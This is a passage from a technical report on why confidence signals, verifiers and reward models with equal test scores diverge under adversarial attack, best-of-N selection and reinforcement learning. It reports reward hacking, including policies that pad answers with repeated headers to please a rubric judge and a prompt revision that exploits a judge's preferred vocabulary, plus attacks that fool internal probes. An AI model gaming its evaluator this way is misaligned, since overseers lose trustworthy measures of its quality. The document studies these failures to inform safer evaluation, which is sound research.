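In most of these experiments, signals that tie on benign data differ under a moderate attack budget and all fail under a large one. The clearest example is the ensembles of Galil and El-Yaniv. At a budget of 0.0005, the attack moved the single network 39% of the way from its benign risk to the worst possible risk, but moved the ensemble of ten only 14% of the way. At ten times that budget, the figures were 95% and 91%. The gap has to close eventually, because once an attacker can rank nearly every error above nearly every right answer, every signal is close to its worst possible risk.

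Two signals can both fail under attack and still have different scores. In the exact tie from Azizmalayeri and colleagues, when both kinds of image were altered, the two signals had AUROCs of 0.514 and 0.337 at 4/255, and 0.285 and 0.075 at 8/255. The gap is slightly larger at 8/255, but this doesn't make either signal useful for a gate, because both now rank images worse than chance.

No fixed number separates a moderate budget from a large one. In Fort's experiment, 1/255 pushed the plain distance below chance when the attacker controlled the enlarged image, but did little harm when the attacker controlled only the original pixels. A budget of 8/255 reversed almost every signal on short answers, yet two models' probes survived it on long ones. The effect of a given budget therefore depends on how many values the attacker can change, what access the attacker has and what the attacker has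 to keep fixed.

This makes a comparison at a single budget hard to interpret. The single ResNet50 and the ensemble of ten have similar risks at 0.00005, 0.086 and 0.069, and they look alike again at 0.005 because both have failed. The difference between them is clear only at the budget in between. The main results of Khanmohammadi and colleagues are all at 8/255, so they don't show whether some of the seven signals would have held up better than the others at 1/255 or 2/255.

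## Why can equal test scores hide such different behaviour?

A test score depends only on a signal's values on the test items. If an engineer changed the signal everywhere else, its AUROC, risk–coverage curve and correlation with other signals would stay the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the same problem in trained predictors. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system with more unknowns than equations. For example, if all we know is that x + y = 10, x could be 3 or 8.

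When a training procedure is underspecified, predictors trained in the same way get similar test scores but have different faults. D'Amour and colleagues trained predictors that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The predictors scored alike on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of misleading training data, where predictors trained in the same way share a fault. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink with which surgeons had marked suspicious lesions. The ink helped to predict the labels in the training data, so any predictor trained there for the best possible score would use it.

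If a signal is fragile because the training data reward a misleading feature, a sturdier signal will have to give up some performance on benign data. If the fragility instead comes from underspecification, a sturdier signal with the same test score may already exist, and the developer has to find it.

A stress test checks a few cases missing from the benign data, while an optimizer searches for the worst case. An attacker who alters inputs can search outside the region where the test data lie. A selection procedure can cause failures even within that region, by favouring outputs so rare that the test set contained hardly any of them.

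### Reach

Suppose that a signal's scores for right answers follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for wrong answers follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difference between a random right answer's score and a random wrong answer's score has mean 2 and variance 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(2/√2) = 0.921

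Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Now suppose that an attacker knows which answers are right and can move every score by up to r. This distance is the signal's reach: how far an optimizer with a given budget can move the signal on one item. The attacker lowers the right answers' scores by r and raises the wrong answers' scores by r, so the gap between the means shrinks from 2 to 2 − 2r:

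attacked AUROC = Φ((2 − 2r)/√2)

A reach of 0.5 gives 0.760, 1 gives chance, and 1.5 gives 0.240. The benign scores contain no information about r, so two signals can have identical score distributions and very different reaches. In the table, each unit of budget moves the invented signals C and D by 0.1 and 0.3 respectively.

| Budget | Reach of C | Reach of D | AUROC of C | AUROC of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
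| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.898 | 0.839 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.760 | 0.240 |
| 20 | 2 | 6 | 0.079 | 0.000 |

The two signals perform equally well without an attack, differ most at a moderate attack budget, and both fail at a large one, as many of the attacked signals did in the image experiments. Real signals will not follow the table exactly, because many scores must stay between 0 and 1, which limits their reach, and because some items are easier to move than others.

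Reach only matters in proportion to the gaps between scores. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the reach and the gaps by ten and leaves the attacked AUROC unchanged. A signal that barely moves can therefore still be fragile if its scores lie close together. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured both quantities for the vision-language models they attacked. For Molmo2 on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, token probability had a benign AUROC of 0.700 and the answer-coupled probe had 0.671. The average gap between right and wrong answers was 0.079 for token probability, and the attack moved it by 0.105 on average. For the probe the gap was 0.135 and the movement only 0.027. Token probability fell to an AUROC of 0.000 and the probe to 0.520. (The average movements cover only the 377 items, out of 1,000, on which the attack passed a stricter test for preserving the answer.)

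Reach also gives a lower bound on the attacked AUROC. If no attack within the budget can move any item's score by more than γ, a right answer that scores more than 2γ above a wrong one will stay above it. The attacked AUROC is therefore at least the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer leads by more than 2γ. In the normal example, the attacked AUROC equals this bound because the attacker moves every score by the full reach.

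Khanmohammadi and colleagues checked whether such a guarantee could hold for any of their signals. They required the guaranteed AUROC to at least match what someone could achieve from the answer's wording alone, for example by knowing that a model's "yes" is right more often than its "no". In 83 of the 84 combinations of signal, model and benchmark, the attack moved at least one item further than the guarantee allows. In the other, the benign AUROC was already below what wording alone could achieve. The guarantee is stricter than necessary, since a signal can remain useful when a minority of items move too far. For the answer-coupled probe on Molmo2 and POPE, 23% of the movable items moved too far.

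Reach explains why these signals collapse but doesn't predict the collapse, because measuring reach for a signal inside the model requires running the attack.

### What a fixed answer leaves free

The signal can move this far even though the model's answer has to stay the same, probably because the model's internal state is so large. In these four models, the final layer represents each token with between 2,048 and 3,840 numbers, and the choice between a token and its closest competitors depends on only a few directions in that space. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that, in every model, less than 1% of the attack's effect on the internal state lay along the eight most important of these directions.

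That figure is slightly above chance, since eight random directions would have captured between 0.2% and 0.4%. The attack also had to avoid changing the answer, which itself discourages movement along those directions. A more direct test extracted the average direction in which the attack moved the internal state and added it while the model processed an unaltered image. This lowered the end-of-answer probe's score by between 0.15 and 0.51, depending on the model, while a random push of the same size changed it by between −0.12 and +0.04. The probe therefore responds to parts of the internal state that the answer does not constrain, which is a kind of underspecification inside a single network.

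The full output distribution restricts the internal state more than the answer alone does. Even so, the attack kept most of its effect on the two ordinary probes under the KL cap of 0.2. In three of the models, the most likely token almost always stayed the same under the cap, but randomly sampled answers still differed measurably from the originals. The cap weakened the attack least on Gemma 3, where the sampled answers differed from the originals no more than two batches from the unattacked model would differ from each other. At least in Gemma 3, then, neither the answer nor the model's observable sampling behaviour determines the probe's score.

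Token probability differs because the KL cap limits it directly. By Pinsker's inequality, if two distributions have a KL divergence of K, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most √(K/2). A cap of 0.2 therefore keeps any token's probability from moving more than 0.32, and a cap of 0.05 keeps it from moving more than 0.16. These limits are too loose to protect the ranking. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the average gap in token probability between right and wrong answers was between 0.03 and 0.25, and an attacker can shift the probabilities of both answers in a pair.

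### Pairs that share an answer

AUROC is an average over pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so it can be split by whether the two answers have the same wording. Suppose a model answers "yes" about two photographs and is right about only one. The wording can't separate the two cases, and the signal has to use something else. If the answers are "yes" and "no", the wording may help. With w as the share of pairs that have the same wording,

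attacked AUROC = w × (AUROC on same-answer pairs) + (1 − w) × (AUROC on different-answer pairs)

This holds exactly for any set of scores, attacked or not, because it only regroups the pairs. On unaltered images, all seven signals had an average AUROC between 0.70 and 0.81 on same-answer pairs, so they carry information beyond the wording. The table shows the split under attack for the answer-coupled probe.

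| Model and benchmark | Share of same-answer pairs | AUROC, same answer | AUROC, different answers | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2, GQA | 0.066 | 0.450 | 0.279 | 0.291 |
| Molmo2, VQAv2 | 0.051 | 0.514 | 0.236 | 0.250 |
| Molmo2, POPE | 0.525 | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.520 |
| InternVL3.5, POPE | 0.498 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Before the attack, the Molmo2 probe had nearly the same AUROC on VQAv2 (0.664) as on POPE (0.671). Khanmohammadi and colleagues say the probe survived on POPE because same-answer pairs are common there and the attack could make the scores of the right and wrong answer overlap in only 36% of those pairs, compared with 99.8% for InternVL3.5.

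The first of these conditions matters less than their account suggests. If only 5.1% of the POPE pairs had shared an answer, as on VQAv2, the attacked AUROC would have been 0.472, still far above VQAv2's 0.250. Most of the difference arises because the probe resisted the attack much better on POPE's different-answer pairs than on VQAv2's. The share of same-answer pairs only determines whether the POPE result is just above or just below 0.5.

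The split also shows how much robustness depends on what the attacker must keep fixed. This attack could not change a signal computed from the wording alone, because the wording stays the same. But that signal would be weak, with an AUROC of about 0.64 for InternVL3.5 on GQA, compared with a benign AUROC of 0.745 for token probability. It would also not protect against a system that picks among differently worded answers, since the system would favour whichever wording the signal overrates.

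### Selection and the top of the ranking

Best-of-N sampling keeps only the highest-scoring of N candidates, so its results depend on a small part of the ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) derive this dependence exactly in *Whether or Where?*, using an approach they credit to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). They replace each candidate's score with its quantile u, the share of the generator's outputs that score lower, so a candidate at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of them. If scores never tie, a random candidate's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

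The winner's quantile is below u only if all N candidates are below u, and this has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, N u^(N−1). Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at quantile u. The expected quality of the selected output is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

This formula depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibrating them without changing their order leaves best-of-N unchanged. As N grows, more of the weight N u^(N−1) falls near u = 1. At N = 64, almost half of it lies above the 99th percentile, and at N = 1,000, 63% lies in the top 0.1%.

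Two more invented signals show how little of this a test may reveal. For signal E, the chance that an answer is right equals its quantile, so Q(u) = u. Signal F is the same except that every answer in the top 0.1% is wrong. The density of right answers under E is 2u and that of wrong answers is 2(1 − u), so E's AUROC is

∫₀¹ 2u(2u − u²) du = 4/3 − 1/2 = 0.833

The same calculation for F gives 0.831. With E, V(N) is N/(N + 1). With F, it is the same fraction multiplied by 0.999^(N+1).

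| N | Quality with E | Quality with F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.899 |
| 31 | 0.969 | 0.938 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.895 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.367 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Signal F does best at about N = 31, and sampling beyond that makes the selected answers worse. The selected answer's score keeps rising, so an operator who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

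An ordinary test would probably miss the problem. A set of 1,000 test answers contains, on average, one answer from the top 0.1%. If half of the answers are right, the standard error of the estimated AUROC is about 0.012, six times the difference between E and F. In the ten-answer example, the confident error at the top of signal A's ranking could have been bad luck or a sign of a defect like this one, but ten answers are too few to tell which.

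Gui and colleagues prove a general version. If two quality curves agree everywhere except in the top fraction d, their best-of-N results differ by at most

(range of quality) × (1 − (1 − d)^N)

For small N, this is at most about N × d times the range, so the defect has little effect until N approaches 1/d. With d = 0.001, the bound is 0.010 at N = 10 and 0.632 at N = 1,000. The actual gap between E and F at N = 1,000 is also 0.632 to three decimal places, so the bound can't be much improved. A curve that rises up to N = 256 therefore doesn't show that N = 10,000 is safe. For any finite pool of candidates, some defect is too rare to show up in the pool but would lower quality at a large enough N.

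The quality curve Q does limit how V(N) can change. If Q never falls, neither does V(N), and V(N) can't change direction more often than Q does. This is because an extra candidate changes the result only when it beats the current winner, so its effect depends on how quality changes just above the winner's quantile. When Q rises to a single peak and then falls, an operator can stop at the first N where another candidate doesn't help, because no larger N will do better. With several peaks, an operator following that rule could stop too early.

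A gate has the same weakness even when nobody selects among outputs. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the threshold never reduces accuracy among accepted cases if and only if there are no "inversion zones", meaning bands of scores whose cases are right more often than the cases above them. Signal F has an inversion zone just below its top 0.1%. Accuracy is 94.0% when the gate accepts F's top 10% and peaks at 95.5% for the top 4.5%, then falls to 89.5% for the top 1% and to zero for the top 0.1%. An operator who makes this gate stricter for safety could therefore make the accepted cases less accurate.

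Inversion zones can also arise through ordinary drift. Doku tested a confidence signal based on the number of past observations on film ratings split by date. Accuracy failed to rise as expected three times, the same number as with random abstention.

### Which errors fill the top

Whether a signal resembles E or F depends on how its errors behave at extreme scores. The simplest model adds an independent error to the true quality: score = quality + error. Suppose quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and half of the answers are right. A score of 5 then requires an error of 4 if the answer is right and 5 if it is wrong. The odds that the answer is right are the probability density of an error of 4 divided by that of an error of 5. A high score is therefore strong evidence of quality if larger errors quickly become rare, but weak evidence if an error of 5 is nearly as common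 as an error of 4.

The table applies this reasoning to three error distributions, each with a scale of 1. Each figure is the chance that an answer with a given score is right. The Laplace distribution falls off exponentially, more slowly than the Gaussian (normal) distribution. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a heavy tail, meaning it falls off more slowly than any exponential.

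| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.818 | 0.731 | 0.754 |
| 5 | 0.989 | 0.731 | 0.685 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.551 |

Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding results for any quality with an upper and a lower limit. With Gaussian errors, the quality of the selected output rises slowly towards the maximum as N grows. With Laplace errors, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average for unselected outputs. In the Student's t example above, the best N is only 11.

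Even a small heavy-tailed component in an otherwise Gaussian error eventually causes the return to average. Making that component rarer only delays the return. The component doesn't show up in most ordinary test scores, because nearly all test items have Gaussian error.

Better overall performance still helps. In simulations with an even heavier tail, where quality ran from −1.73 to 1.73, Gui and colleagues raised the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95. The best budget rose from N = 12 to N = 32, and the drop in quality from the best budget to N = 512 shrank from 0.495 to 0.296. So performance on ordinary data helps predict how soon and how badly selection will fail, even if it can't be used to tell whether selection will fail.

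The reassuring result for Gaussian errors depends on the errors having the same spread at every level of quality. Suppose again that right answers have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, but that wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that right and wrong answers are equally common. The AUROC is 0.814. A second signal, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and a gap of 1.26 between the means, has the same AUROC, and its highest scores almost always belong to right answers. With the first signal, however, an answer that scores above about 4.6 is more likely to be wrong than right, and an answer that scores 6 has only a 6% chance of being right.

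When a score has Gaussian errors whose size varies with answer quality, best-of-N generally converges on the quality level with the noisiest scores. If bad answers have the noisiest scores, selection becomes worse than choosing at random. In one such simulation, the score put 82.8% of pairs in the right order, yet the quality of the selected output peaked at N = 32 and had fallen 0.600 by N = 512. A verifier could plausibly behave this way if it scores ordinary correct answers reliably but strange wrong ones erratically.

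A safety gate placed before selection doesn't necessarily prevent such failures. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) simulates a gate that wrongly accepts a rare class of unsafe outputs, after which a reward model picks the highest-scoring output among those accepted. The reward model makes extreme overestimates more often for unsafe outputs than for safe ones. Unsafe outputs rose from 2.3% of selections at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192, while the average true reward fell from about 0.786 to 0.200. Choosing at random among the accepted outputs kept the unsafe share near its starting level. The simulation was built to produce this problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it shows that a gate's error rate on ordinary data can be a very poor guide to its error rate after selection.

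*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had earlier reached a similar division for quality that has no upper limit. It considers outputs that score above a threshold as that threshold rises. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of these outputs returns to the average for all outputs. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, their average quality grows without limit. Both results assume that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems untrue in practice. This assumption matters because the uneven signal above failed despite its light tails. Kwa and colleagues' measurements suggested that real reward models had light-tailed scores.

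Researchers disagree somewhat about what to measure. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that the tail of the score distribution, rather than any aggregate metric, determines how far selection can safely go. This is practical because scores are available without checking which answers are right. But E and F can have the same score distribution and still differ completely at N = 1,000. The shape of the distribution is informative only with an assumption about how error relates to quality. Without one, someone has to check the true quality of top-scoring outputs, as Gui and colleagues do.

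### When training changes the model

The formula for V(N) assumes that every candidate comes from a generator that doesn't change, so one large pool of scored and checked candidates is enough to estimate the result for every N up to the size of the pool. Training the generator on the scores breaks this assumption, because each update changes which outputs it produces. A score that only one output in a thousand reached before training may be common afterwards. The top-ranked outputs may then be of a kind that nobody checked, so the old curve Q(u) no longer applies.

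Rarity also stops being a protection under optimization. If a model produces some flawed but high-scoring output once in a million attempts, best-of-1,000 sampling will find it on about one question in a thousand, and the search starts again with each new question. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that training can make such behaviour common and reusable across inputs. The model doesn't have to gain a new ability, because a language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however small, and training only has to increase it.

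Best-of-N selection also limits how far the outputs can move from those of the original model. The KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 for N = 1,000. Training has no such limit unless developers impose one, which they often do by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. But KL divergence is a poor measure of harm. At N = 1,000, selection by E and selection by F have the same limit, although one yields a quality of 0.999 and the other 0.367. Wahi notes that a small change can do harm when a flaw lies close to the model's existing behaviour, and that a large change may be harmless if the evaluator remains accurate.

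A KL penalty may offer almost no protection when scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original. Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a million. Raising this to one in a hundred increases the average score by about 20, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. Raising the probability of scores above a million from one in a trillion to one in a hundred thousand gives the same increase, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. The model would behave almost exactly as before, except that it would very rarely produce outputs with enormous scores and possibly no real merit.

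This proof shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a KL penalty would increase both the score and the divergence, in which case real quality might improve too. A calculation about the best possible optimizer can overstate the danger from a real one, which may never find the flaw. But a harmless training run doesn't reliably show that a signal is safe, because the run may have stopped too soon to find the flaw.

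Reach also changes during training. An attacker who alters an image works against fixed weights, so a developer can at least measure how far the signal moves. But when a signal comes from the model's own probabilities or internal activations, each training step can change how the internal state relates to the signal, so a reach measured before training may no longer be correct. If developers also repair the signal between training runs, the model adapts to the repaired version. Wahi treats this as a separate process from training against a fixed evaluator.

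Flaws can persist without any change to the model's weights. Wahi describes a production system in which an automated search revised the model's prompt. One revision used vocabulary that an AI judge preferred, and the share of explanations passing the judge's check rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. If a developer adopts such a prompt, every later answer starts from instructions that already exploit the judge's weakness.

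## Does the more accurate judge give better results when its score is optimized?

A more accurate judge usually gives better results under best-of-N sampling, but less reliably under training. A judge here is any model that scores or compares responses, including a reward model. Its accuracy is the share of response pairs in which it ranks the better response higher. If each pair contains a random right answer and a random wrong one, accuracy equals AUROC. Developers measure accuracy on a fixed set of responses, but training applies the judge to responses from a model that is learning to score well.

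### How a score trains a model

In best-of-N sampling, the judge only picks among finished responses. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to each prompt and the judge scores them. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The changed policy writes the next batch of responses, and the process repeats.

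Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far each update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each response with others to the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the judge only has to pick the better of two responses, and the update makes the policy favour that response more strongly than a frozen reference copy of the model does. Online DPO uses new pairs from the current policy throughout training.

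### The first measured curves

To see whether a rising score reflects real improvement, researchers need a second score that nobody is optimizing. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as this reference, because human ratings would have cost too much. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They optimized a GPT-3 series language model against each proxy, using best-of-N and PPO. The reference score rose at first and later fell, even though the proxy score kept improving.

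Two formulas fitted the reference score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, and let R be the gain in the reference score:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. With best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Quality declines slowly as N increases, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. If quality peaked at N = 100 and the formula still held, quality would return to its starting level at about N = 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

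With reinforcement learning, the reference score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N both to improve the reference score and to damage it, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their curves looked more alike when the reference score was plotted against the proxy score instead, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

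Proxies gave better results when they were larger or had more training data. Gao and colleagues also tested whether two proxies with the same loss on held-out data would be equally robust if one was larger and the other had more data. They found weak evidence for this, using the reference score at N = 1,000. This supports the use of ordinary test scores, but all the proxies had the same architecture and learned from the same source of labels, so the result may not extend to judges built in different ways. The reference was also a reward model much like the proxies, and the experiment leaves out any difference between the reference's scores and what people want.

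### The same curve with a rubric

Many developers now train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on questions from a different benchmark and graded its answers with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much.

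For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's reference score both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. The table gives the reference scores and training-rubric rewards for all the models.

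| Subject and model size | Peak reference score (%) | Mean reference score, steps 400–600 (%) | Mean training reward, steps 400–600 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 98.0 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 96.9 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 97.2 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 94.8 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 96.2 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 92.7 |

The size of the gap between the judges is weak evidence, since one judge may simply be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness could not make one score fall while the other rises. Claude's own errors could still have changed as the policy changed, so Yang and colleagues looked at the answers. The late ones consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late answer on the science questions ran to the length limit. This suggests that the answers had really become worse.

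One variant of the training randomly dropped about half of the criteria from the reward at each step. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model then fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points under ordinary training. The two runs had similar peaks (69.8% and 67.5%) and similar late training rewards (95.7% and 94.8%), so neither measure would have shown the difference in their declines.

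### Similar accuracy, different outcomes

These curves show that optimization eventually goes wrong, but not whether accuracy predicts how soon or how badly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models built from Llama 3 8B. They made the models differ by reversing a different share of the preference labels in each training set. Each model then took a turn as the reference, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

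(score after optimizing the proxy − starting score) / (score after optimizing the reference − starting score)

All three scores come from the reference. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helped predict the results, especially for best-of-N, but proxies with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. Under heavy best-of-N selection, the reference score hardly declined with one reference but declined for nearly every proxy with another.

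Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. Calibration error had almost no predictive value, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-N when it was measured on pairs of middling and poor responses, but for PPO when it was measured on pairs of the best and middling responses. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest this is because PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring responses, so mistakes near the top matter more.

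*R-Align* (2026) provides a clearer case with two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had comparable scores on three standard benchmarks for reward models. Each then served as the judge in training Qwen3-8B under the same set-up. The training reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, Qwen3-8B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, but with RRM-32B its average score on those tests collapsed. This is only one pair of judges, and the more successful one came from the same model family as the model being trained, which may have helped.

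### Judges that reason before the verdict

If judges with equal accuracy can give different results, a less accurate judge may sometimes give better results than a more accurate one. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found this repeatedly when they trained models to write short stories. They compared answer-only judges, which output only a verdict on which of two stories is better, with reasoning judges, which write out reasoning before the verdict.

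Raychev and colleagues trained the reference, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the story with more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label about 22,000 more pairs, and trained judges with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters on those labels. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judge agreed with the reference more often than the answer-only judge did at every size.

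Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies with online DPO. The judge compared each pair of new stories in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if the verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, they saved a sample of the policy's stories for the reference to compare. They used these comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds in favour of the higher-rated policy.

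| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings. Its average lead of 126 points means the reference would prefer its policy's stories about 67% of the time. Five of the intervals exclude zero, but they account only for chance in the comparisons between stories. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might give a different lead.

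Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by 130 points on average compared with 60. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the reference fell from 803 to 501. (The two ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions are comparable.)

These results don't establish that reasoning makes a judge worse. The answer-only judges learned from examples of correct verdicts, whereas the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts whatever the reasoning behind them. Either the reasoning or the training method could therefore explain the difference. The reference was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may have shared preferences with the answer-only judges. A check with a different, larger Qwen3 model was inconclusive.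 It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 pairs from the best snapshots, or 52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%. Highly rated stories also weren't necessarily varied. In the setting where policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak had the same opening line.

A smaller experiment avoids the difference in training method. Raychev and colleagues saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, produced a better policy than the version from step 300, which was 82.3% accurate. This is some evidence that the most accurate version of a judge may not be the best one for training, though the comparison again relies on the same reference to evaluate the policies.

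The DPO loss offers a possible explanation. For one pair of responses, the loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and Δ measures how much more strongly the policy favours the better response over the worse one, compared with the frozen copy. If the judge picks the wrong response, the sign of Δ flips, which changes the gradient of the loss by β times the gradient of Δ. That gradient differs from pair to pair, so two judges with equal error rates can push the policy in different directions if they err on different pairs. Raychev and colleagues did not test whether this explains their results.

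The quality of the judge still mattered in the study. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak rating was 1,488 with an answer-only judge of 4 billion parameters, 1,549 with one of 8 billion and 1,719 with one of 14 billion. Increasing the judge's size therefore raised the peak rating even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

### Why the spacing of scores matters

A judge's accuracy and its best-of-N results both depend only on the order in which it ranks responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Two judges that rank every response identically can therefore perform equally well in best-of-N at every N but very differently in reinforcement learning.

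Their argument starts from the size of the training signal. In the simplest kind of policy, each possible response y has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and raising it makes the response more likely. If the policy writes y with probability π(y) and the judge gives it the score r(y), the gradient of the average score r̄ with respect to that logit is

π(y)(r(y) − r̄)

A response that scores close to the average therefore has almost no effect on training. Squaring these gradients and adding them up gives

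Σ π(y)²(r(y) − r̄)² ≤ Σ π(y)(r(y) − r̄)²

The right-hand side is the reward variance, which is the variance of the judge's scores over the responses the policy writes. If this variance is small, the whole gradient is small.

Suppose a policy writes a good response about half the time, a poor one about half the time, and gibberish very rarely. Two hypothetical judges, G and H, rank these three kinds of response correctly and use the same range of scores.

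| | Good response | Poor response | Gibberish | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge G | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Judge H | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0.000025 |

The initial gradient for the good response is 0.25 with G and 0.0025 with H, so learning starts 100 times more slowly with H. The two judges already have the same range, so rescaling their scores to a common range would not help. Nearly all of H's range separates gibberish from everything else, and this policy hardly ever writes gibberish.

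Razin and colleagues prove that when the reward variance is low, the gradient starts small and can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective are also small. The time needed for any fixed improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result covers ordinary language models as well as the simple policy above, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

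For the simple kind of policy, they prove that the policy can improve arbitrarily slowly with a perfectly accurate judge and quickly with one that misranks nearly every pair. The inaccurate judge scores one good response much higher than all the others, so the policy soon learns to produce it. They also prove that the best judge can depend on the policy. For example, H would be a useful judge for a policy that wrote gibberish half the time.

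Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with six reward models. One had perfect accuracy by construction because it used the reference's own scores, compressed into a narrower range but kept in the same order. The reference score rose much more slowly with this judge than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in the reference score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial judge, and six reward models are too few to estimate the correlations precisely.

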